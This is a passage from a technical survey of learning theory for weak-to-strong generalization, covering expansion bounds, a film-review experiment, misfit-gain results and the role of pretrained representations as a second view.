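- If we apply it to a supervisor that abstains, each missing label counts as a mistake, so the supervisor has to label at least two thirds of each class.
- The training objective contains c, so a developer would have to know the expansion in advance.
- Restated for S alone, it requires mistakes in S_bad to expand to S_good with c above α/(1 − α), the level at which copying becomes a net loss. This threshold is only 0.12 at α = 0.11, but it rises to 0.49 at α = 0.33.

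Their own correction theorem applies for any c above zero, but it doesn't always guarantee an improvement. For a stable student with a weak error of α, the tighter bound falls below α only if c exceeds (1 − α)/(2 − 3α), which is 0.53 at α = 0.11. The two constants measure expansion in opposite directions, so the older condition may be easier to meet with an accurate supervisor.

They also seem to go too far in arguing that, under conditional independence, the restated theorem covers only a student that is already perfect. This is true if q is zero, but expansion that holds for all sets also holds when we exempt small ones. With q = 0.05, α = 0.30 and w = 0.32, the restated theorem applies and gives the same 5% as Blum and Mitchell's formula.

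### The film-review experiment

Lang and colleagues tested their bounds on the keyword rule and the linear SentenceBERT student from their film-review example. They used 25,000 IMDb reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. The rule labelled only 6% of all reviews.

The researchers paraphrased each mislabelled review to create a neighbour with a correct weak label. A paraphrasing model first rewrote the review without either keyword, and GPT-4 then rewrote the result to include the correct one. For example, "an incredible burden" became "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". A classifier trained on correct labels filtered out paraphrases whose meaning seemed to have changed.

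The constant c is then the share of mislabelled reviews whose paraphrase falls in V, divided by the share of correctly labelled reviews in V. The researchers trained five students on random samples of the labelled reviews and took the lowest ratio as their estimate. This procedure needs true labels, which an overseer may not have.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
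| Student's weak error | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Measured expansion c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The bound is below the supervisor's error for negative reviews, where the student corrected mistakes, and above that error for positive reviews, where the student did not.

Counts among 1,000 labelled reviews illustrate the worst case under the bound. For negatives, the supervisor makes 110 mistakes and the student disagrees with it 120 times. Given the measured expansion, at worst 90 of these disagreements are corrections and 30 are new errors, which leaves 50 errors. For positives, the supervisor makes 330 mistakes and the student disagrees with it 290 times. These disagreements could consist of 123 corrections and 167 new errors, which leaves 374 errors. An expansion of about 0.56 instead of 0.50 would have lowered the bound for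 positives to the supervisor's error rate.

The researchers also measured expansion in the direction that Wei and colleagues' theorem uses. For negatives it was 0.17, above the threshold of 0.12. For positives it was 0.32, well below the required 0.49, so the theorem doesn't apply to the positives.

On the unlabelled reviews, the student was wrong on 16% of negatives and 29% of positives, and the bounds were 37% and 33%. The supervisor had labelled almost nothing, but these error rates are much lower than guessing would produce. The student classified 81.8% of test reviews correctly, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on correct labels and 50.1% for the bag-of-words student trained on the rule's labels.

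For labelled reviews, the student's errors in the table are meant to be the worst of five runs, but the paper elsewhere gives a mean error of 4.5% on negatives, which is higher than the table's figure. Both are far below the supervisor's 11%. On positives, the student's mean error was 30.9%, slightly better than the supervisor's 32.9%, though the error varied by several points between runs. The finding that no correction occurred therefore describes the worst run rather than the average.

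The calculated bounds leave out instability, which is a more serious gap. For labelled negatives this probably doesn't change the conclusion, since the student would have to be unstable on about a quarter of them before the bound exceeded the supervisor's error. The bound for unlabelled negatives is much more fragile, because each percentage point of instability adds about four points to it and the theorem stops applying at roughly 2% instability.

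Stability also distinguishes a good student from a copy of the rule. If we ignored it when measuring expansion, an exact copy would score a perfect 1, because it is right about every correctly labelled review and paraphrase. Measuring directly how often the SentenceBERT student changes its answer between "an incredible burden" and "a horrible burden" would therefore strengthen the evidence considerably.

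The search for the worst set is a heuristic, so its five training runs may miss a function in F with much lower expansion, which would make the true bound higher. On the other hand, the researchers generated only one suitable paraphrase per review, which tends to underestimate the size of a neighbourhood. The experiment covers one dataset and one linear student on fixed representations, so it is evidence that the theory can explain such a case, but not that large fine-tuned models usually meet its conditions.

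### Later work

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) tests Lang and colleagues' formula outside text, on a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. With neighbours defined by the model's internal features, the formula gave an error bound of 0.32. The bound held but was loose. The actual error was 0.17, which was lower than the supervisor's.

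Other researchers have used the theory to design or justify training methods. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the bounds to argue for reducing label errors while keeping the mix of training examples similar. The mix matters because discarding all the hard examples would lower α but could leave hard cases without labelled neighbours. *COSMOS* (2026) assumes expansion to justify learning from the labels that parties exchange in federated learning, where they train models without pooling their data.

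Lang and colleagues prove theorems for classification and leave reward models, which score answers by quality, to future work. *DC-W2S* (2026) begins to address these with a model that scores individual steps of biological reasoning. The paper proves that training for stability among neighbours adds no complexity penalty to the sampling bound. This helps with the sampling half of a guarantee, but the link between weak and true error still depends on the data.

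Some recent theories prove gains without any expansion assumption by analysing a specific kind of model. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study two-layer networks with a random first layer and a student wider than its teacher. For certain target functions, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's roughly hundredfold. For other targets or stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) instead relates the gain to how far the student ends up from its teacher. It builds on the idea that training projects the teacher onto the set of functions the student can represent.

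## Supervisor errors that the student's representation cannot express

Some supervisors give numbers instead of classes, such as a quality score for an answer or the predicted solubility of a molecule. The usual measure of error is then the mean squared error, so we can treat every function as a point in space and the mean squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between their points. Training a student on weak labels then means finding the point closest to the supervisor among those the student can reach. The resulting guarantee depends on the direction of the supervisor's error relative to the set of functions the student can represent, rather than on independence.

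### Why the gain equals the misfit

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) treats a pretrained student as a fixed representation with a trainable last layer. The representation turns an input into a list of numbers, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them. Sums and multiples of functions in the hypothesis class F therefore also belong to F, which makes F a flat set, like a plane through the origin.

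Let f* be the true function and g = f* + e the supervisor's, so that e is the supervisor's error. We can split the error into two parts at right angles:

e = e_in + e_out

Here e_in is the function in F closest to e, and e_out is what remains. Writing ‖·‖² for the mean square of a function, we have

supervisor's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

Suppose F contains f* and the student has unlimited weak labels. The closest function in F to f* + e is f* + e_in, so the student inherits e_in and training filters out e_out. The student's mean squared difference from the weak labels, which Charikar and his co-authors call the *misfit*, is ‖e_out‖². Therefore

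supervisor's error − student's error = misfit

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is 2. The inherited part, e_in, plays the same role here as error covariance did for classification.

A limit on the size of the weights turns F from a plane into a bounded region, but the region is still *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Charikar and his co-authors prove that the gain is then at least the misfit. Let s be the student's function, the closest point in F to g. A small step from s towards f* stays inside F, so it can't bring us closer to g. The angle at s between the directions to f* and g is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem becomes an inequality:

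‖g − f*‖² ≥ ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f*‖²

This proof assumes nothing about the supervisor, but it doesn't guarantee a large gain. If F contains g, the misfit is zero and the student copies its supervisor.

In the earlier film-review example, a weak error of 15% was compatible with a true error of either 11% or 23%. The squared-error result avoids this ambiguity because it relies on a convex set of predictors. A set of two or more classifiers that answer only yes or no is never convex, because the average of a yes and a no is an answer they can't give.

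### Randomly flipped labels as a special case

Co-training fits this picture if F contains every function of the student's view x2. Let the true label y be +1 or −1, let x2 be sufficient, and suppose the supervisor flips each label independently with probability α. The function of x2 closest to the weak labels is their average at each value of x2:

(1 − α)y − αy = (1 − 2α)y

A flipped label is off by 2, so the supervisor's mean squared error is 4α. The student is off by 2α on every example, so its error is 4α². The misfit is 4α(1 − α), exactly the difference between the two errors. At α = 0.30, the supervisor's error is 1.20, the student's is 0.36, and the misfit is 0.84.

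The student predicts 0.4 for every positive and −0.4 for every negative. It inherits some error because flipping a label always moves it away from the truth, which pulls the average towards zero. Each prediction still has the correct sign, so taking the sign removes the remaining error of 0.36.

A student with a lower squared error than its supervisor can still be less accurate when we take the sign of its predictions. If unsafe programs are labeled +1 and safe ones −1, the earlier code reviewer has a squared error of 1.40 on equal numbers of each. The student predicts −0.2 for unsafe programs and −0.8 for safe ones, which lowers the squared error to 0.74. But both predictions are negative, so taking the sign gives the earlier student that never flags anything, which is less accurate than the reviewer. As before, the student needs a different threshold.

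### When the student cannot represent the truth

Let A be the error of the best function in F, which is the error the student would have after training on unlimited correct labels. For a flat F, Li and Cai give the exact result:

student's error = ‖e_in‖² + A

gain = ‖e_out‖² − A

The developer observes the misfit, which now mixes e_out with the part of the truth that the student can't represent. Charikar and his co-authors show that the gain is at least the misfit minus a correction proportional to √A. For a flat F we can work out the constant:

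gain ≥ misfit − 2√(A × misfit)

This guarantees a gain whenever A is less than a quarter of the misfit. With a misfit of 0.84, the gain is at least 0.66 if A is 0.01, but no gain is guaranteed once A reaches 0.21.

A large misfit can also mean that the student got worse. If the supervisor is perfect, the student's entire misfit is its own error. Charikar and colleagues showed this with small artificial networks by having an eight-layer network supervise a two-layer one. The misfit matched the student's *loss* of accuracy. The same happened when the two-layer network supervised the eight-layer one, after they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The larger network had learned the worse representation, so it was no longer the stronger model in the relevant sense.

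They also tested the result on real molecules, using MolBERT, a transformer pretrained on chemical structures, as the student and eight much smaller transformers as supervisors. The student's error should roughly equal the supervisor's error minus the misfit. On a dataset of lipophilicity, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, this prediction was 0.90 for the best supervisor, and the actual error was 1.07. Across all eight, the actual error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than predicted, as we would expect if MolBERT can't represent the truth exactly. The supervisor with the lowest predicted student error still produced the best student, but calculating the prediction requires the supervisor's true error, and hence some correct labels.

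### Extending the result to classification losses

Abhijeet Mulgund and Chirag Pabbaraju, in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the argument to *Bregman divergences*, a family of error measures that obey a version of Pythagoras' theorem. One member is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probabilities:

D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

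KL divergence isn't symmetric. For example, D(0.9‖0.5) is 0.37 but D(0.5‖0.9) is 0.51. Ordinary training on weak labels minimises D(supervisor‖student), while the theorem requires a student that minimises D(student‖supervisor). Such a student's cross-entropy loss on the truth is lower than the supervisor's by at least the remaining D(student‖supervisor). The weak labels must be probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because yes-or-no labels would make this divergence infinite for any student that is less than certain.

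The convexity assumption also fails for logistic classifiers, because the average of two is usually not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers, which adds a correction of order √(c/k) for c classes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) uses a different argument to remove the assumption.

They tested the method with k = 100, using GPT-2 to supervise three larger models of the same family on four text datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and the loss fell as the misfit grew. But the gain was smaller than the misfit, contrary to the theorem. The gain and the misfit agreed much better when the researchers measured error against the best strong model instead of the true labels, so the discrepancy probably arose mainly because the students couldn't represent the truth.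 The theorem guarantees a lower loss but nothing about accuracy, which is a real limitation, as the code reviewer's student shows.

### Overlap between the two representations

The misfit result treats the supervisor as a given function and doesn't explain the source of the supervisor's error. The source matters because similarity between supervisor and student hurts when the error is noise and can help when it is an omission.

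*Discrepancies are Virtue* analyses noise. Its supervisor can represent the task well but has learned it from only n noisy labels, so a different sample would have produced different errors. Each model relies on a limited number of directions, or independent combinations of features. The supervisor has d_w of them, the student has d_s, and d_o measures the overlap. If the student trains on N weak labels and the features are Gaussian, then

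student's variance / supervisor's variance = (d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)) / d_w

where variance is the part of the error that comes from the supervisor's noisy training labels. Noise in the shared directions reaches the student in full. Noise in the supervisor's other directions averages out as N grows.

The table applies the formula to the dimensions in the paper's simulations, 200 for the supervisor and 100 for the student.

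| Weak labels N | Variance that remains, overlap of 10 | Variance that remains, overlap of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.5% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 6.0% | 45.6% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 45% |

The paper connects this to independence with the example of recognising a car's brand. If the supervisor relies on the overall design and the student on the logo, the supervisor's errors depend on design features that are almost unrelated to the logo, so they act like independent label noise for the student. The assumption of nearly perpendicular representations thus replaces the assumption of conditionally independent views, and both models can receive the same photograph.

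The guarantee is weaker for systematic errors. The paper shows only that the student's systematic error is at most the supervisor's plus a term for what the student can't represent. In simulations where noise was no longer the main source of error, the student could fail to beat its supervisor. With an overlap of 90, it beat the supervisor but not an identical student trained directly on the supervisor's n original labels. Since human reviewers probably make many systematic mistakes, reducing noise addresses only part of the oversight problem.

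Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, cover omissions. They compare the weakly trained student with the same model trained on correct labels. The mean squared gap between their predictions is approximately

‖P_s(1 − P_w)y‖²

To calculate it, we take the true labels y, remove what the supervisor's main features can express, and keep what the student's main features can express. The student therefore falls short on exactly the parts of the task that it could have learned but its supervisor couldn't. The missing factor in Hara and Hino's experiment is an omission of this kind. More overlap helps here, because a supervisor whose features cover more of the student's features leaves out less.

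Their toy example contains both kinds of error. The true label y has mean square 1, and the supervisor's only useful feature mixes y with unrelated noise. In the version with 60% signal, the supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y plus noise. Its error is 0.40, of which 0.16 comes from predicting 0.6y instead of y and 0.24 from the noise. The student has a feature equal to y, so it filters out the noise and inherits only the 0.16.

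The student also has a very large number of random features, which let it fit the weak labels almost perfectly on its training examples. It effectively stores the supervisor's noise in these features, which have almost no effect on new examples. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*. A student that reproduces every weak label in its training set may still outperform its supervisor, so low training loss is poor evidence that the student will copy the supervisor's errors on new examples. Wu and Sahai study an extreme case in which the weak labels are barely better than random guesses, and find a sharp transition between students that perform near chance and students that generalise.

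The value 0.16 is the square of 0.40 because of a general lower bound on the student's error. Suppose the supervisor is the best fit within its own flat set and the truth f* has mean square 1. Then the average product of the supervisor's error e and f* is −‖e‖², so e has a component that points directly away from the truth and has mean square ‖e‖⁴. A student that can represent the truth can also represent this component, and reproduces it. The student's error is therefore at least the square of the supervisor's, however different their other features are.

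Developers often train a single linear layer on a frozen language model, and the theory describes this case directly. For full fine-tuning, the theory relies on evidence that a pretrained model changes so little that it behaves approximately like a linear model with fixed features. Xue and his co-authors also found that, across 52 language models, their overlap measure correlated strongly with the student's error, even when they fine-tuned all of a 7-billion-parameter student. This supports the theory's account of trends, but it doesn't show that the formula gives the right error for any particular model.

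### Supervisors with equal errors and unequal value

Since the student inherits only e_in, a supervisor's own accuracy can be a poor predictor of the student's. In Li and Cai's example, the same supervisor error of 5 leaves the student with an error of 3 or 6. These figures arise if, for example, the supervisor's error splits into perpendicular parts of 4 and 1, and A = 2. The student's error is then 1 + 2 = 3 if it filters out the larger part, and 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's, if it filters out the smaller one.

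The problem remains even when the developer knows exactly how the supervisors' errors correlate with one another. Li and Cai prove that, given enough dimensions inside and outside F, the same correlations are compatible with any student error from A up to A plus the full error of the combined supervisors. A developer who weights supervisors by accuracy can therefore choose very badly. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 10, of which the student inherits 0.1, and another has an error of 2, all of which the student inherits. If the student can represent the truth, training on the less accurate supervisor leaves it with one-twentieth as much error as training on the other.

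The analysis covers any student whose predictions are a linear function of the labels, including kernel methods and gradient descent with a preset stopping time. It does not cover nonlinear fine-tuning or choosing new training settings for each set of labels. It also shows that unlabelled data isn't always enough to determine which supervisor is better for a given student.

### Filtering by early stopping and regularisation

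If the student's hypothesis class contains the supervisor's function, there is no e_out to filter out, and with unlimited labels and complete training the student copies the supervisor. It can still improve on the supervisor if it learns the truth faster than the errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that greater size alone can be enough. Its models are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained second layer. The student differs from the supervisor only in having many more units and stopping its training early.

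Gradient descent learns some components of a function faster than others. After training time t, a very wide student has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of a component with speed ψ. Suppose the truth has speed 1 and a component of the supervisor's error has speed 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the truth but only 4.9% of the error component, so the component's mean square in the student is 0.24% of its value in the supervisor. By t = 500, the student has also learned 99.3% of the error component.

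The squared improvement that Oliveira and Paquette found arises in this setup. They measure the truth's complexity by its degree, as with polynomials. For 100-dimensional inputs, a truth of degree 2 and a supervisor with a million units, the supervisor's error is of order 1/100 and the student's is of order 1/10,000. They also prove that no stopping time gives more than this squared improvement. With unlimited training time, the student's error returns to the supervisor's.

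In place of independence, the student here must learn the truth early and most of the supervisor's errors late. If the truth combines simple and complex components, training long enough to learn the complex ones also makes the student learn some errors, and the improvement can fall short of the square. The best stopping time depends on the degree of the truth and on the supervisor's error, so a developer would need prior knowledge or some correct labels to choose it.

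This model resembles a language model much less than a linear layer on pretrained features does. Its first layer is random, its inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and Oliveira and Paquette take the student to be infinitely wide. For ReLU units, their result also assumes that the features behave like Gaussian ones, an assumption they support with simulations.

Regularisation can have a similar effect. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, keeps a fraction ψ/(ψ + λ) of each component, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1 and the same two speeds, it keeps 91% of the truth and 9% of the error component. Oliveira and Paquette cite Moniri and Hassani's result that a student in this setting can surpass its supervisor through better regularisation. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds a related effect for stochastic gradient descent in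 linear regression, where the student filters out noise left over from the supervisor's training.

### Too few labels to copy the supervisor

In Zeinalpour and Najafi's active-bottleneck model, the student has m weak labels and more than m adjustable weights, so many functions besides the supervisor's fit the labels perfectly. The student learns the one with the smallest weights. This restricts it to an m-dimensional subspace, which may keep more of the supervisor's signal than of its noise.

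Whether the student improves depends on the number of labels m, the noise level and how quickly the variation in the inputs declines from one direction to the next. The student may improve for every m up to the number of weights, only for a middle range, or for two separate ranges with a gap between them. The condition for improvement is therefore that the number of labels suits the particular data, and this replaces the independence condition.

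This seems to contradict *Discrepancies are Virtue*, in which more weak labels always reduce the variance. If the student's representation excludes the supervisor's errors, extra labels only average out the remaining noise. But if the student avoids those errors only because it has too few labels to learn them, extra labels let it learn them. Zeinalpour and Najafi find both cases when they give the student more random features than its supervisor. When labels are the scarcer resource, adding too many eliminates the gain, but when features are scarcer, more labels help.

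The model is linear and has no pretraining, so its thresholds don't transfer to language models, though the general pattern may. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study by Busbridge and others on training language models on other models' outputs. In that study, adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the gain despite a large difference in capacity.

### A student that learns new features

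All the models so far have fixed features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that learns its own. Each example has two patches that carry signals about the label and one that is noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard. The supervisor is a linear network, which can't use the hard signals because each can appear with a positive or negative sign, so a linear detector would be right as often as wrong. The student is a two-layer network that can respond to both signs.

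The supervisor uses the easy signal to label examples correctly, but when an example contains only a hard signal, it guesses and is wrong half the time. The student can learn the hard signal from the correctly labeled examples that contain both. If 30% of examples contain both signals and 10% contain only the hard one, the supervisor mislabels 5 of every 40 examples with a hard signal, or 12.5%, so its majority answer for the hard signal is correct.

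The easy and hard signals act much like the two views in co-training, and examples with both connect them. The theorem requires examples with both signals to be common enough relative to those with only hard signals, but it doesn't require the signals to be independent.

With little data, the student fits every weak label, including the wrong ones. Depending on the number of examples, it may still reach nearly the lowest possible error or overfit harmfully. With abundant data, it reaches nearly zero test error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the wrong labels. In the researchers' experiments, continuing to train until the student fitted all the labels raised its test error almost to the supervisor's.

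Like a language model, this student learns features, but it starts from small random weights. A pretrained model might already represent the hard signal, and would then only have to connect it to the label.

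## Whether pretraining gives the student a second view

When the student and supervisor receive the same text, the main candidate for a separate student view, x2, is the student's representation of that text, which pretraining shapes before the student is trained on weak labels. To serve as a second view, the representation must make the true label easy to recover and the supervisor's mistakes hard to recover. Theories of pretraining mostly prove the first property. They assume that the final classifier is trained on correct labels, so we have to work out separately what they imply for weak labels.

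### Redundant views

The weakest assumption comes from Sridharan and Kakade (2008), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*. Once we know one view, the other may add at most ε of information about the label:

I(Y; X2 | X1) ≤ ε and I(Y; X1 | X2) ≤ ε

Two sufficient views satisfy this with ε = 0, because either one alone determines the label. Their method uses unlabelled data to discard pairs of predictors (one per view) that often disagree. They prove that the remaining pairs include one whose average loss exceeds the lowest possible by at most √ε, plus a term for the limits of the two hypothesis classes. For ε = 0.01, the √ε term is 0.1 on a loss scale of 0 to 1.

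This bound has no term for dependence between the views. If x2 is a copy of x1, ε is zero and the bound is at its best. But every predictor then agrees with its own copy, so checking for disagreement rules none out. The theorem shows that requiring agreement does little harm, but this requirement can help only if the views differ.

*Contrastive learning, multi-view redundancy, and linear models* (Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu, 2020) applies a similar assumption to contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell real pairs of views, such as the two halves of a document, from mismatched ones. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the mean squared differences between the best prediction from each half alone and the best prediction from both. If the learned representation has enough dimensions, a linear classifier on it can come within about (√ε₁ + √ε₂)² of the best prediction. When ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.01, the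 bound is 0.04.

The number of dimensions depends on what else the two halves have in common. Tosh and colleagues introduce a hidden variable, such as the topic, that makes the halves independent once we know its value. If it has 50 possible values, 50 dimensions are enough. More dependence generally requires a hidden variable with more values, and if the halves are identical, it needs a different value for every input. With one dimension per input, a linear classifier can reproduce any labelling, so it can fit the supervisor's mistakes as well as the correct labels.

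### Predicting one part of a text from another

Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, study a task closer to language modelling, in which a model learns to predict x2 from x1. If the two are independent given the label, x1 helps only by revealing the label, so the best prediction is

ψ(x1) = sum over classes y of P(y | x1) × (average of x2 in class y)

With two classes, ψ(x1) lies on the line between the two class averages, and its position on that line shows how probable the positive label is. A linear classifier can therefore recover the label from ψ, and the number of correct labels it needs grows only with the number of classes.

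If x1 determines the label, the formula gives ψ only two values, one for each class. Pretraining would then have created the second view by discarding everything except the label. A student that sees only ψ can't distinguish a positive that the supervisor labelled correctly from one that it mislabelled, so it can't copy the mistakes, even if the supervisor read the same x1. It learns to classify perfectly as long as the supervisor is right more often than not in each class.

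In real text, the two halves of a document share more than sentiment. If the first half of a film review discusses monsters, the second half probably does too, whatever the reviewer thought of the film. Perhaps the halves are independent only once we know both the sentiment and the genre, in which case ψ encodes both. Suppose a quarter of positive reviews are about horror films, and a keyword rule treats "horrible" as negative. The rule is wrong on 60% of positive horror reviews and 8% of other positive reviews, or 21% overall. A student that can tell horror from other genres follows the majority label in each group, so it is wrong on every positive horror review, or 25% of all positives. A student whose representation encoded only sentiment would make no mistakes on positive reviews, because the rule labels most of them correctly.

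Lee and colleagues allow for such hidden variables and for some dependence that remains after we account for them. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the student's mean squared error, beyond that of the best predictor, by

σ²d₂/n + (ε_CI² + ε_pre²)/β²

Here n is the number of correct labels, d₂ is the number of dimensions of x2, and σ² is the noise in the labels. ε_pre measures how far pretraining fell short of the best prediction, ε_CI measures the remaining dependence, and β measures how strongly x2 reflects the label and the hidden variable. More labels shrink the first term but not the second, and doubling ε_CI quadruples its contribution. In simulations that mixed a growing share of x1 into x2, the student's error rose with the measured dependence. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning the representation might remove the second term. But with weak labels, fine-tuning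 could also restore the details the student needs to copy its supervisor.

They prove that ε_CI is zero in a simple model of documents, where an author chooses a mixture of topics and then draws every word independently from it. In real documents, each sentence builds on the last, so the condition can hold only roughly.

### Contrastive pretraining as graph cutting

Many image models pretrain on pairs of altered copies of one picture, such as two crops of a photograph. Two crops of a dog photograph share the dog's pose, background and lighting, so they are far from independent given the label "dog". *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) replaces independence with a condition on a graph, much as Balcan and colleagues did for co-training. Each point in the graph is an altered image. A link joins two points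 that could come from the same original, and its weight is the probability of drawing that pair.

Their pretraining objective is to minimise

−2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

where f(x) is the representation of x, x⁺ is another copy of the same original, and x⁻ is a copy of a randomly chosen image. The first term pulls linked images together and the second pushes random pairs towards unrelated representations. They prove that the solution matches, up to a linear transformation, the one that spectral clustering uses to cut a graph into groups with few links between them.

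The guarantee depends on two quantities. The first, δ, is the error rate of the best guess at the true label from an altered image. The second, ρ, measures how well connected the graph is inside its clusters. If we cut the graph into half as many pieces as the representation has dimensions, at least one piece will have a fraction ρ or more of its links leading outside it. A linear classifier trained on correct labels then has an error of at most δ/ρ², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If δ is one in a million and ρ is 0.01, this bound is about 1%.

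Milder alterations make the two copies more alike and so more dependent. When the alteration is a small amount of random noise, the guaranteed ρ shrinks in proportion to the noise, so halving the noise quadruples the bound if δ stays the same. But δ also falls, because slight noise almost never turns an image of a dog into one of a cat. Strong dependence is therefore tolerable when the classes are far apart. HaoChen and colleagues compare this to a chain of images in which each is nearly identical to the last. After many steps, the current image may be almost independent of the first, given the class.

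The theorem applies to any labelling that rarely changes when the input is altered, which may include the supervisor's verdicts. The keyword rule changes its verdict whenever a paraphrase drops the keyword, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a pretrained model to represent that rule. But a reviewer who approves of any confident-sounding answer would also approve of most paraphrases of it, so a linear classifier could copy that reviewer's mistakes.

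We can also calculate what a student would learn from weak labels on this kind of representation if the representation has enough dimensions and a heavy penalty keeps the classifier's weights small. The student's prediction for an example is then proportional to the supervisor's average verdict on other altered copies of the same originals. The student therefore corrects the supervisor's mistakes if most alterations would remove them, and otherwise copies them. This resembles the argument of Lang and colleagues, in which copying a mistake makes the student fit the correct labels of neighbouring examples less well.

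### Several cues in one example

A single input can also contain more than one cue to its label. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) treats such "multi-view" data separately from data with only one cue. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) apply the idea to weak supervision in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. As in Oh and colleagues' model, the supervisor can use only easy cues, and the student learns the hard ones from *overlap* examples, which contain both kinds.

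Suppose there are 1,000 safe programs and 1,000 unsafe ones. Of the unsafe programs, 200 contain only an easy cue, such as a call to a notorious function, 300 contain only a hard cue, such as unusual data flow, and 500 contain both. The safe programs contain neither. The supervisor flags a program exactly when it contains the easy cue, so it misses the 300 unsafe programs with only the hard cue.

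| Student's rule | Disagreements with the supervisor | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if the easy cue is present | 0 | 300 |
| Flag if the hard cue is present | 500 | 200 |
| Flag if either cue is present | 300 | 0 |

A student that can use both cues fits the weak labels best by copying the supervisor, despite the 500 programs that contain both cues. A student restricted to the hard cue does better than the supervisor, because the supervisor flags most programs with that cue. This advantage depends on how many programs contain both cues. If only 250 did and 450 contained only the easy one, the hard-cue rule would disagree with the supervisor 750 times. A student that never flags anything would disagree only 700 times, but it would miss all 1,000 unsafe programs.

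Overlap therefore helps only if something discourages the student from relying on the easy cue alone. A penalty on large weights can do this. When two cues usually occur together, giving each a weight of ½ produces the same total as giving one a weight of 1, but the sum of squared weights is half as large. The hard cue then has some influence even when it occurs alone.

Shin and colleagues prove an error bound by adapting expansion, which here requires right answers on correctly labelled overlap examples to spread to neighbouring hard-cue examples that the supervisor got wrong. Suppose the supervisor mislabels half of the examples that have only a hard cue. For a perfect and stable student, the bound on the error on those examples is 1 − c, where c is the expansion constant, so it is lower than the supervisor's 50% only if c exceeds one half. The share of overlap examples doesn't appear in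 this bound, but it matters because it limits how many examples the student can learn the hard cue from.

In a synthetic test, the student started with 100 examples that had only the easy cue and 100 that had only the hard one. Overlap examples, which had both cues, were then added five at a time. Most of the improvement over the supervisor came on examples with only the hard cue. In another experiment, a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised Llama 3 8B on 19 text datasets, with only a linear layer trained. The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of overlap examples, although on some datasets it fell below the supervisor's when there were too few.

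Nobody can directly observe which cues an example of real text contains, so the researchers estimated the overlap. If the supervisor has low confidence on an example, their algorithm classifies it as having only hard cues. From the rest, it selects the examples whose representations most resemble those of the hard examples. Raising the share of selected examples also removes many that the supervisor was unsure about, so some of the gain may come from more accurate labels. That would make the gain weaker evidence that the student learned hard cues from overlap.

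### Building two views

A developer could also try to construct the views. Researchers have split the features of an example by hand, at random or with an algorithm. Rothenberger and Diochnos (2023), in *Meta Co-Training*, instead used the representations of different pretrained image models as views. With correct labels for 10% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a small classifier reached 82.7% accuracy on one model's representation (DINOv2) and 80.9% on another's (CLIP). Co-training a classifier on each representation and combining their predictions gave 85.1%.

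Most of this gain probably came from combining predictions, because accuracy fell as the classifiers labelled more images for each other. An ordinary ensemble reached 84.3%. A revised method reached 85.8%, but it uses correct labels to check whether one classifier's labels help the other. The researchers suspect that the unrevised method failed because one view was more informative than the other, rather than because the views were dependent.

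Their evidence for independence is weak, however. They trained a network to predict one representation from another, then tried to classify images from the predictions. Accuracy never exceeded 0.156%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing, which they took as a sign that the views were independent. But by Lee and colleagues' formula, if two informative views are independent given the class, the best prediction of one from the other should still reveal the class. Near-chance accuracy suggests that the prediction network failed to learn.

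Different kinds of data, such as an image and its caption, might provide more separate views. Pan and Woodard (2025) analyse this case in *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training Under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift*, but they assume conditional independence rather than derive it from the use of two media. The assumption may not hold, because a photographer who finds a scene confusing may both take an unclear picture and write a vague caption.

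### What hiding information would cost

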